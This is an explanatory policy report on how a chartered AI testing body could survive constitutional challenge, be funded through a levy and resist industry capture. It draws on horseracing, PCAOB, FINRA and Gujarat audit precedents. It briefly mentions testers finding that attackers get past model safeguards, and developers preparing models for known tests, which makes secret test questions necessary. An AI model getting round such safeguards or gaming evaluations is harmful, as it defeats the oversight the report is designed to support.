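The Fifth Circuit has the better argument on injunctions, where the FTC has no stated role. The case is closer on fines, since the FTC can cancel a fine and can suspend it in the meantime. Much of the disagreement is about whether an agency controls a private body if it could write a rule to restrain that body but has not. Congress can avoid that dispute by requiring the agency's prior approval in the statute that charters an AI body.

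The Fifth Circuit distinguished the Authority from FINRA. The SEC can investigate and sue by itself, withdraw FINRA's recognition and remove its directors for cause. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. FINRA also cannot sue in federal court to enforce the securities laws. But the court expressly declined to say whether FINRA's own arrangement is constitutional, so copying it would reduce the legal risk without removing it.

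### *Consumers' Research* and the rulings since

On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, its most important recent case on private nondelegation. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that makes communications services affordable in underserved places. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private company to manage the fund and prepare the financial projections used to set each quarter's payments. The challengers argued that this gave the company public power.

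The Court disagreed. As Duncan summarises the decision, the FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget, gave it binding directions and could review its work from scratch. The company made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". Its projections had no legal effect until the FCC adopted them. An agency may take recommendations from a private body as long as it keeps the power to decide.

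Three days later the Court cancelled the judgments in all three horseracing cases and told the appeals courts to reconsider them in light of *Consumers' Research*. Such an order does not decide who should win. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, holding that the FTC has the final say over the key provisions on both rules and enforcement. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers again, reasoning that starting an investigation has practical effects that a financial projection does not. The Eighth Circuit had not issued a new decision by July.

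The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the Authority can keep working in most of the country. FBT Gibbons reports that litigation has stopped enforcement in Louisiana and West Virginia.

Oklahoma, West Virginia, Louisiana and several racing organisations asked the Supreme Court to take the Sixth Circuit case in May 2026. Their petition (State of Oklahoma, 2026) describes a "delegation of law-enforcement and rulemaking power" to a private body. The Justice Department's answer, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), describes a private body that proposes rules and assists the FTC. The Court's decision could depend on which description it accepts. The Court does not seem to have announced whether it will hear the case.

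The Fifth Circuit also rejected a due process claim. The Act bars people with a financial interest in the horses it covers from the Authority's board and from the independent seats on its committees, and the challengers could not prove that any director had a forbidden interest. An AI testing body whose directors worked for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have much more difficulty defeating such a claim.

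The Authority lost a separate case over its fees in April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, a federal court in Kentucky held that a fee formula based on prize money was "arbitrary and capricious", the standard courts use to strike down unreasonable agency decisions. The court applied that standard even though the Authority is a private body.

### Who controls the overseers

The Fifth Circuit found that the Authority is private under the *Lebron* test because private parties incorporated it and the government appoints none of its directors. The president therefore does not have to choose the directors.

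The libertarian Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that a director who exercises significant federal power is an officer, whatever Congress calls the corporation. Otherwise, it says, the government could escape the Constitution by working through private companies. The Fifth Circuit replied that the private nondelegation doctrine already prevents this, since a private body with public power must answer to an agency. That reply holds only if courts enforce the doctrine seriously. If the Supreme Court adopted Cato's view, the directors of any testing body with binding powers would need a government appointment.

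The president has gained more control over the agencies that supervise private bodies. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision overrules *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed such limits. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will.

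The Federal Reserve may be an exception. The same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, one of its governors, could stay in office while her case continued. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls the decision narrow, resting on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. It would be unwise to design an AI agency assuming that courts would treat it like a central bank.

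If the Fifth Circuit is right about *Lebron*, a private charter can protect test results from politics much better than it can protect the decisions based on them. After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer promise most agency heads a secure term, but it could let a private body's directors report that a model was dangerous without risking dismissal by the White House. The president could still press the oversight agency to ignore them, and the nondelegation doctrine requires that agency to make the final decision.

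### Analysis: which parts of the AI proposals would stand

No court has ruled on an AI testing body, so these ratings are predictions based on cases about coal, securities brokers and horse racing. Where a power needs a charter, the rating applies only if Congress passes one.

| Feature | Likely result | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Advising an agency on tests and thresholds | Stands | *Consumers' Research* |
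| Running tests and reporting the results to an agency | Probably stands | *Consumers' Research* |
| Writing binding rules that an agency approves and can change | Probably stands | *Adkins*; all three horseracing courts |
| Demanding a company's records without agency approval | Uncertain | Sixth Circuit for, Fifth Circuit against |
| Blocking a release without prior agency review | Exposed | *Alpine*; Fifth Circuit |
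| Expelling a developer from the market without prior agency review | Exposed | *Alpine* |
| Ordering all developers to slow down | Highly exposed | *Carter Coal* |

Hassabis's first stage, in which labs voluntarily share models for the body to test, raises little difficulty. His compulsory second stage would invite a challenge like Alpine's if the private body alone could declare that a model had failed. He also suggests that the body might coordinate a slowdown. Letting it impose one would be riskier still, because developers with seats on the board could then restrict their rivals' output.

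Suppose a charter gives the body 30 days to test a model, and on day 20 it finds that attackers can easily get past the safeguards. If the body can issue a ban by itself, the developer loses sales before any official has examined the evidence. The government could argue that this case differs from Alpine's because Alpine faced the end of its whole business, while this developer can still sell its older models. That argument is reasonable, but there is little reason to depend on it, because the body could instead send its finding and a draft order to the oversight agency, which would have ten days to sign, change or reject it.

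Even with a private body, the agency would still need a few experts of its own who could understand the results and act within those ten days. If it approved every order without reading it, a developer could challenge an approval as arbitrary even if the charter was valid.

The 30-day wait is probably safe if Congress sets its length, since the body would be applying a legal deadline rather than making policy. Letting the body extend the wait whenever it wanted more time would be riskier. Letting it change the definition of a frontier model every quarter without agency approval would also be riskier, because that definition decides which companies the law covers.

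A charter's provisions on rules would be safer if they followed FINRA's law instead of NERC's, because the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules, whereas FERC can only reject a NERC standard or send it back. NERC's arrangement may well be lawful, since FERC can reject a standard as bad policy, which the FTC could not do with the Authority's rules in 2022. But judges often describe a proper supervisor as one that can approve, disapprove or modify rules. For penalties, NERC is the better model, because its fines cannot take effect until at least a month after it files them with FERC, while the Authority's apply immediately.

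A purely voluntary body avoids both constitutional limits because it holds no public power. SAFA, as the companies have reportedly planned it, could write any standard and expel a member without an agency's approval, although antitrust law would still apply. The limits would apply if Congress gave SAFA's decisions legal force. For example, if a law allowed only SAFA-certified auditors to examine frontier models, an auditor that lost its certificate would be legally barred from that work and could bring much the same case as Alpine.

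## Who pays, and what payment does to independence

A testing body whose charter survives in court still has to pay for staff and computing. Without money from Congress, it needs another payer, who may want something in return. The payer's leverage depends mainly on whether it can stop paying and whether it chooses the tester.

### Six sources of money

| Source | Who can cut it off | What the payer gains |
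|---|---|---|
| Voluntary dues | Any member, by leaving | A voice in the rules and a better reputation |
| Fees per test | Any developer that can skip the test or go to another tester | A result it can show to customers |
| Statutory levy | Congress, or the oversight agency if it approves the budget | Some public trust in the industry, but no bargaining power |
| Fines | Nobody directly, but income falls when companies behave well | Nothing |
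| Insurance premiums | The insurer, or developers that drop their cover | Better information about the insured risks |
| Philanthropy | The donor | Influence over which risks the body studies |

SAFA will probably rely on dues, the simplest way to fund it at the start. A nuclear operator that stopped paying INPO's dues would lose its insurance, but a SAFA member could leave without a comparable loss. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that some company representatives are optimistic about a future relationship with the US government. Such a relationship could eventually give SAFA a levy.

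Charging a fee per test threatens a tester's independence when developers can choose among testers, because a lenient tester will get more work. If the law allowed only one tester, developers could not shop around, but the tester's income would rise and fall with the number of new models. After a year with few new models, it might have to lay off specialists it could not easily rehire.

Fines have the same problem, and FINRA budgets as if it will collect none. An insurer has a steadier reason to pay for tests, but only up to the limit of its policies. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to fund tests for the larger accident. Philanthropic money keeps the testing body independent of developers, unless the donor's fortune is in AI shares. It suits start-up costs better than permanent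 ones, since donors can lose interest.

### The levy behind audit inspections

Audit firms pay only a small part of what the PCAOB spends overseeing them. According to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a levy to cover the board's annual budget, less the registration and annual fees it collects from audit firms. Listed companies pay the levy if their shares were worth more than $75 million on average in the previous year. Larger investment funds and brokers also pay it.

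Each listed company's share of the levy is

*Lᵢ = T × mᵢ / Σ mⱼ*

Here *T* is the total that listed companies owe, *mᵢ* is the company's average monthly market value, and Σ *mⱼ* is the combined value of all the companies that pay. If *T* is $280 million and a company makes up 0.5% of the combined value, it owes $1.4 million. Congress wrote the core of this formula into the Act, as CustomsMobile's copy of the statute shows.

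Investment funds pay at a lower rate than companies. The original funding rule counted only a tenth of a fund's value, so a $250 million fund paid as much as a $25 million company, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking*. Brokers pay based on their capital, and the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* on brokers' fees lists those with $5 million or less as exempt.

Large companies pay most of the cost. In the levy's early years, Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that the 1,000 largest would pay 87% of the total, while just under two-thirds of companies would pay $1,000 or less. Even the 1,000 largest would each pay less than 0.1% of the total on average.

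The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million. Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026* puts the levy at $306 million, with $280.3 million from listed companies and funds, and $25.7 million from brokers. Audit firms' fees can therefore cover at most $56 million, less than a sixth of the budget.

Thousands of listed companies fund the board, which does not inspect them. If audit firms paid for everything instead, the few that audit most large companies would supply much of the money for their own inspections, and they could complain about the cost whenever the board wanted more inspectors. Charging listed companies also passes the cost on to shareholders, who benefit from reliable audits. Company funding is not perfectly neutral, because some listed companies would prefer quicker and cheaper audits. It also does not protect the board's staff from other temptations, as a leak of inspection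 plans to the audit firm KPMG later showed.

No payer can cut off the PCAOB's funding, but the SEC can reduce its budget. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes almost a year of negotiation. The board sent an outline of its plans in March 2025, the SEC replied with guidance, and the board submitted a preliminary budget. The SEC responded in November, the board adopted a final budget on December 19, and the SEC approved it on January 22, 2026.

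Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports that the cuts followed pressure from the SEC. The total budget fell by 9.4%, and the board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817. According to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, the chair's salary fell by 52% and other members' by 42%. SEC chair Atkins (2026), in *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget*, defended close control of the budget, arguing that the levy "functions as a tax". He has a point, since companies cannot refuse to pay.

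A levy moves control of the money from the industry to the oversight agency. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president probably shares that control. A president who disliked a testing body's findings could press the agency to cut its budget the following year. Congress could not safely remove the agency from the budget process, because the Supreme Court counted the FCC's approval of its contractor's budget as a sign of proper control. But a charter could set a minimum budget or require the agency to publish its reasons for any cut.

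### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on whether payers influence inspectors took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit in three seasons of the year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The rules included several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify a firm that filed a false report. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while taking the measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

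Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly put 233 factories under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
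- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some factories under the old rules, without the auditors expecting it. For dust from boilers, auditors had reported 7% of these factories above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the factories just below the limit, while the engineers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory as within the limit.

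The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the factory was not paying them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

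The researchers then measured pollution at factories in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction came mainly from water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. When they capped the most extreme readings, the researchers found a smaller reduction of between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

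The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the factories that cleaned up in response to honest reports were the dirtiest ones, which were the most likely to face serious penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

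The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, since every factory under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still make up the numbers. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. However, they followed the reform for only two years, and auditors and checkers might learn to collude given more time.

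The results persuaded Gujarat's regulator to change its system in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require random assignment, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator followed the advice to set auditors' fees in advance.

SAFA reportedly plans to certify auditors, but certification did not stop many of Gujarat's auditors from reporting false readings. A testing body could instead collect the levy, assign an evaluator to each developer, pay the evaluator a fixed fee and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Under several pending bills, developers would still pay the evaluators who test them.

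This would be harder for AI than for pollution. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model because they prompt it differently or give it different tools, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of dishonesty than two conflicting dust readings. A lottery also needs enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the experiment's first year, while few organisations can test a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and for AI that might mean keeping the same evaluator for two or three years.

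### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies and banks that issued the debt usually paid for the ratings that investors relied on. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how payment affected ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that bundle many loans. The team that monitored ratings afterwards made more accurate judgements than the team that dealt with business, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and an agency that investors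 paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

These studies are less conclusive than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the payment systems at random. Mistaken assumptions about house prices also contributed to the bad ratings. Still, Griffin and Tang's evidence is informative because both teams worked for the same company and had access to its expertise.

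In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This made it harder for issuers to pay only for a favourable result, but they could still choose the agency. Frontier AI developers release new models so often that the prospect of repeat business could easily influence an evaluator, even if every contract required payment upfront.

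### Dividing a $300 million budget

A levy on AI developers would have far fewer payers than the PCAOB's. To use invented numbers, suppose a testing body needs $300 million a year and covers four developers with annual revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion.

| Developer's revenue | Equal shares | Share of revenue | In proportion to revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
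| $60 billion | $75 million | 0.125% | $180 million | 0.3% |
| $30 billion | $75 million | 0.25% | $90 million | 0.3% |
| $8 billion | $75 million | 0.94% | $24 million | 0.3% |
| $2 billion | $75 million | 3.75% | $6 million | 0.3% |

As a percentage of revenue, equal shares would cost the smallest developer 30 times as much as the largest. A young developer may well be losing money already, and paying another 3.75% of its revenue could determine whether it builds a frontier model. The larger companies would benefit if it didn't, which would support the complaint that they want regulation to keep out competitors.

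Payment in proportion to revenue solves that problem but creates another if the developers can leave. The largest developer supplies 60% of the money, so its departure would cut the budget from $300 million to $120 million. To make up the difference, the other three would have to pay 0.75% of their revenue instead of 0.3%, which would raise the smallest developer's bill from $6 million to $15 million. Knowing this, the body's managers could hesitate to publish a bad result about the largest developer, even if it never threatened to leave.

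A cap on each company's contribution helps only a little. If the cap is 40% of the budget, the two largest developers pay $120 million each and the other two cover the remaining $60 million. The smallest pays $12 million of that, or 0.6% of its revenue, which is three times the rate the largest pays. The largest could still remove 40% of the budget by leaving.

The best financial argument for a statutory charter is that compulsory payment removes this leverage at no cost to the small companies. The largest developer could still lobby Congress or the oversight agency to lower the levy, and would have a strong reason to, since it would pay 60% of it.

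The PCAOB's example suggests spreading the cost over the businesses that rely on the tests. If 5,000 large corporate customers of frontier models paid an average of $60,000 each, they would raise the same $300 million, and the testing body would not depend much on any one of them. These customers would probably want the models they buy to be safe, but they would also want them quickly. Collecting from so many companies would take more work, and Congress would have to define who counts as a customer.

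The formula also needs a number that outsiders can check. Market value works for the PCAOB because stock markets publish it every day. AI revenue is harder to measure in a company like Google, which sells AI as part of search, advertising and cloud services. A developer that gives its model away might owe nothing under a revenue formula, even though testing the model costs just as much. Congress could add a minimum payment based on the computing power used in training. Congress would be wise to put the formula in the statute, since a court has already struck down one that the horseracing authority wrote for itself.

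### The plan to separate the money

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose dividing the work into three financially separate parts. One organisation, taking no money from AI companies, would write the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Industry would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The evaluations would be done by institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights non-profit.

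The case for protecting the specifications is sound. The American Petroleum Institute left drilling rigs out of its own offshore safety guidance, so even an honest inspector could not have found a rig in breach of it. But a complete ban on industry money may be stricter than necessary. The PCAOB writes auditing standards with money from the companies whose accounts the auditors check, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* on listed companies' fees describes the same formula for funding the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules. Neither example proves that the standards are good, but a compulsory levy at least prevents a company from withdrawing its money over a rule it dislikes.

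The ban would also leave a body that receives no appropriations with few sources of money. The most likely is philanthropy, perhaps with contributions from allied governments. That could be enough to write specifications, because that takes fewer people and much less computing power than running the tests.

Industry funding for shared testing tools seems a reasonable compromise, since every evaluator would otherwise have to build its own. Developers would still gain some influence, because evaluators tend to run the tests that their tools make easy. Developers would also know the tools well enough to prepare their models for the tests, so the body would have to keep its secret questions on systems that developers cannot access.

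The plan is least specific about who pays for the evaluations, yet the evidence from Gujarat and from credit ratings suggests that this matters most. A good reputation is not enough to keep an evaluator independent. Gujarat's audit firms changed their behaviour when their incentives changed, and people inside the same rating agency reached different judgements depending on their jobs. If developers could choose between RAND and a more lenient institution, RAND would have a reason to become more lenient. Assigning evaluators to developers and paying them from a central fund would fill this gap.

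Under the plan, developers would sign multiyear agreements that tie funding to model access, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either one. This improves on annual dues, but an evaluator whose five-year agreement is about to expire has a reason to avoid upsetting the company that must renew it, whereas a levy would need no renewal unless Congress gave it an end date.

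Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also want protected funding for tests of privacy and other rights. Developers and security agencies have less reason to pay for these tests than for cyber tests, so they would be an obvious choice for cuts when budgets shrink. Congress could reserve part of a levy for them.

### Would money from Congress be steadier?

A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times CAISI's present budget. The draft would also establish the office in statute. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year. Either amount would greatly expand CAISI's budget, but both are less than a third of the PCAOB's.

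An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money. The appropriations committees decide each year how much to provide, and they can provide much less than the authorised amount. When FedScoop described the draft, its sponsors had not formally introduced it as a bill or said when they would.

A shortage of money can weaken a testing requirement without any change in the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. Developers could therefore release untested models whenever CAISI lacked the staff to keep up. Similarly, if a private body had a 30-day deadline and enough staff to test four models a month, but developers submitted six, two could reach the market untested.

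A levy does not fully protect a body from Washington's budget process. The White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, even though its money comes from companies. The board had to withhold 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, but it can spend withheld money the following year, so the cut is closer to a delay. The government shutdown of October and November 2025 also delayed the SEC's response to the board's budget.

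The levy seems steadier than appropriations. The PCAOB lost less than a tenth of its budget in a year when its supervisor, the SEC, wanted savings, and it still had 36 times as much as CAISI. One year is weak evidence, and a more hostile SEC could make larger cuts. Developers cannot withdraw appropriations as they could dues, but a lapse in appropriations can stop an agency's ordinary work altogether. A charter could guard against both withdrawal and lapses by letting the testing body collect last year's levy automatically until the oversight agency approves a new budget.

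## Who sits on the board, and who watches it

A levy stops developers from withholding money, but they can still influence a testing body through its directors, its staff and the information it needs from them. A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this was the normal outcome. A rule that costs a company millions gives it a strong reason to lobby, while each member of the public gains too little from it to follow the details.

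### How capture happens

Developers can capture a testing body without bribing anyone or breaking a rule. Suppose the body plans to require that models refuse 99% of requests for help with making a pathogen. The developers say 95% is the most anyone can achieve, and only they have the data to check. The employee drafting the rule used to work for one of them and may want to return. The public members of the board are part-time and defer to the industry members, who know the subject better. The body then adopts 95% as the requirement.

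| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public members hold most seats | Industry directors outvote everyone else | Public members defer to the experts or have ties of their own |
| Outsiders nominate the public members | Companies choose their own critics | The nominators choose political allies |
| Staff must wait before joining a developer | Employees do favours in the hope of a job | Good candidates refuse to join the body |
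| The body publishes its decisions and reasons | Particular companies get private exceptions | The important facts are secret |
| An outside auditor reviews the body | Poor work continues because nobody inside admits it | The auditor wants to keep the contract |
| An agency can overrule the body | Rules that suit only the industry take effect | The agency favours the industry too, or does nothing |

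### FINRA's public majority

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a proposal for a supervised AI regulator, reports that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small, medium-sized and large firms voting separately, so the largest firms cannot fill every industry seat.

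The public majority is thin. If all ten industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors to win. The board also fills the public seats itself, which could easily favour candidates its current members find agreeable. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a concern about "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest gradually move the board away from the public's priorities.

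A ban on business relationships would also miss many of the ties in AI safety, where people often know one another well. An opinion article in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, objects that METR received some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This does not show that anyone influenced METR's findings, but a charter should make board candidates disclose family ties, donors and shareholdings as well as business contracts.

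Hassabis wants a board with a majority of independent technical experts, alongside industry, government and open-source representatives, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Thomas thinks judgement and political skill matter more for governors than scientific fame, because the staff would write the rules and run the tests. He wants two or three more independent governors than industry governors, all serving staggered terms of more than four years.

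Under his plan, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates. Each would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent governors, and the oversight agency could veto anyone they approved. This would produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let developers reject anyone they expect to be strict. Consulting the industry without giving it a veto would be safer. The agency could appoint a few public members directly, though a court might treat the body as part of the government if the agency appointed most of the board.

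Thomas prefers that developers elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company owns a seat. But with only three members, two companies voting together could decide every election, so he accepts that each founding developer may need its own seat until the membership grows.

### Brokers with bad records

The public majority on FINRA's board has not kept repeat offenders out of the industry. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) examined the public records of every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, defined to include settled customer complaints, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations. Roughly a third of these advisers had offended more than once.

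Advisers with a past offence were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work in the industry again within a year. FINRA had the same records as the researchers and the power to bar advisers.

The study is good evidence of leniency but weaker evidence of capture. Some companies settle complaints that have no merit, and the study did not compare FINRA with a government agency doing the same job. The study was also possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' records. Outsiders could not do a similar study of AI developers unless a charter required the testing body to publish comparable records.

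Brokers can ask an arbitrator to delete a customer complaint from the public record, which is called expungement. For years a broker could bring the request against his own employer, which often had no reason to oppose it, and a customer who had already settled had little reason to attend. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, found that brokers who had obtained expungements were about 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. If arbitrators had deleted only false complaints, these brokers' rate of new misconduct should have been much closer to the average.

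In 2023 FINRA tightened its process for removing customer complaints from brokers' records. Three randomly selected arbitrators now have to all agree, and state regulators can take part. A testing body would face similar requests from developers that consider a bad result unfair. It could keep the original result public with a correction beside it, and let only the oversight agency approve a removal.

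### The leak to KPMG

The audit board, the PCAOB, has strong formal protection against industry influence. The SEC appoints all five of its members, and no more than two may be accountants by profession. Even so, one of the companies the board inspects got the board's inspection plans from members of the board's staff.

KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had done badly in the board's inspections. In 2015 it hired a board employee, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine. Other board employees, including one who hoped for a job at KPMG, supplied later lists. Senior KPMG partners used the information to recheck those audits before the inspectors arrived. A KPMG partner reported the scheme in 2017, and in 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating in its internal training exams.

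The extra checks may have improved the selected audits, but the inspectors could no longer learn much from them about KPMG's other work. Leaking secret test questions would spoil an AI test in the same way.

A one-year ban on joining a developer would have delayed Sweet's move, but an employee willing to wait for a job would still have had the same motive. The body would therefore also have to limit how many people can see each test and record who opens it.

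Cooling-off periods would be expensive in AI. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for an engineer's total pay. If 20 engineers left each year and the body paid each of them that much to stay out of the industry for 12 months, it would spend $20 million a year, about 7% of the $300 million budget in the earlier example. That is probably worth paying, because an unpaid ban would make it hard to recruit anyone who might want to work for a developer later.

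Thomas would let developers lend engineers to the committees that draft rules, while separate enforcement staff would audit companies. The division is sensible, but an engineer on loan still expects to return to an employer whose costs depend on the draft. The body should publish who wrote each draft and have a permanent employee defend it to the board.

### The attempt to abolish the audit board

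Politicians can still abolish a regulator that resists the industry. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year and ended the levy that pays for the board. Supporters of the bill considered the board expensive and thought the SEC could do its work. Opponents feared that experienced inspectors would leave during the transfer.

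The Senate's parliamentarian advised in June that the provision did not meet the rules for a budget bill, which can pass with a simple majority, so the Senate dropped it. The board survived, but Congress could still abolish it through an ordinary law.

The SEC has also repeatedly changed the board's leadership. It replaced all five members in 2017 and removed the chair in 2021, and the next chair resigned at the SEC chair's request in July 2025. Some turnover is healthy after a scandal like the KPMG leak. But board members who expect a new administration to replace them may avoid decisions that would anger it.

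Private regulators also face criticism in principle. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the publication had called a year earlier for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies, which it described as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The article still considers the model promising for AI because ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow.

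A later Congress could repeal any charter, but the statute could provide that if the body closes, its records, secret tests and funding pass to an agency and developers still have to submit their models for testing. The public would lose some expertise in the transfer.

### The agency above the board

The Cato Institute describes how government gradually took control of private securities regulation. In the 1930s, SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted exchanges to lead while government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After the exchanges and brokers' associations fell short, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency began to review and change many more of their decisions. Cato thinks some of this was justified but warns that closer supervision brings back the delays a private body was supposed to avoid.

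Cato proposes that Congress charter several specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows its subject. The federal cybersecurity agency could supervise the body for hacking risks, the health department could supervise the one for biological risks, and CAISI could set minimum requirements for all of them. No single board would control the whole system. But a model that can both hack and design pathogens would have to go through two bodies, and the country has few qualified testers even for one.

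Thomas prefers one body overseen by an agency built from CAISI's model-testing staff, separate from NIST but still within the Commerce Department. Commerce often promotes the industries it deals with. Thomas accepts this and gives expertise more weight than formal independence because the president can now control any agency's leadership.

A private regulator can satisfy its members by writing one set of rules that meets the legal minimum and then stopping. To prevent this, his agency would have the unusual power to ask for a rule on a particular risk by a fixed date, and to write its own if the private body failed to respond adequately. To limit political interference, the agency would have to take public comments, give reasons and stay within the subjects listed in the statute. Developers could challenge its decisions in court.

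All of this helps little if the agency and the body both favour the industry. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could audit the two together. It already has a similar duty under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires it to review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years.

### Meta's objection

Meta wants decentralised oversight, in which each developer makes sure its own products are safe and no private or public body governs them all, according to ETV Bharat. Meta's chief executive reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body.

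There is a serious argument for letting companies test their own models. A company knows its model better than an outsider does and can fix a problem without waiting for a committee. If one body writes the tests for everyone, a mistake in them can make every developer miss the same danger, whereas companies with separate methods might catch different ones. Under a shared body, Meta would also have to show unreleased models to an organisation that its rivals helped to create.

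A developer that misjudges its model does not bear all the harm, and outsiders cannot tell whether its private tests were any good. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, writes that Meta's self-governance measures seemed intended mainly to forestall government scrutiny, and that jury trials later revealed the company had concealed evidence of harm to children and teenagers. She uses the example against AI self-regulation in general, but it counts most directly against leaving each company to check itself. Under a common minimum test, Meta could still run as many of its own tests as it liked.

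### Steele's objection

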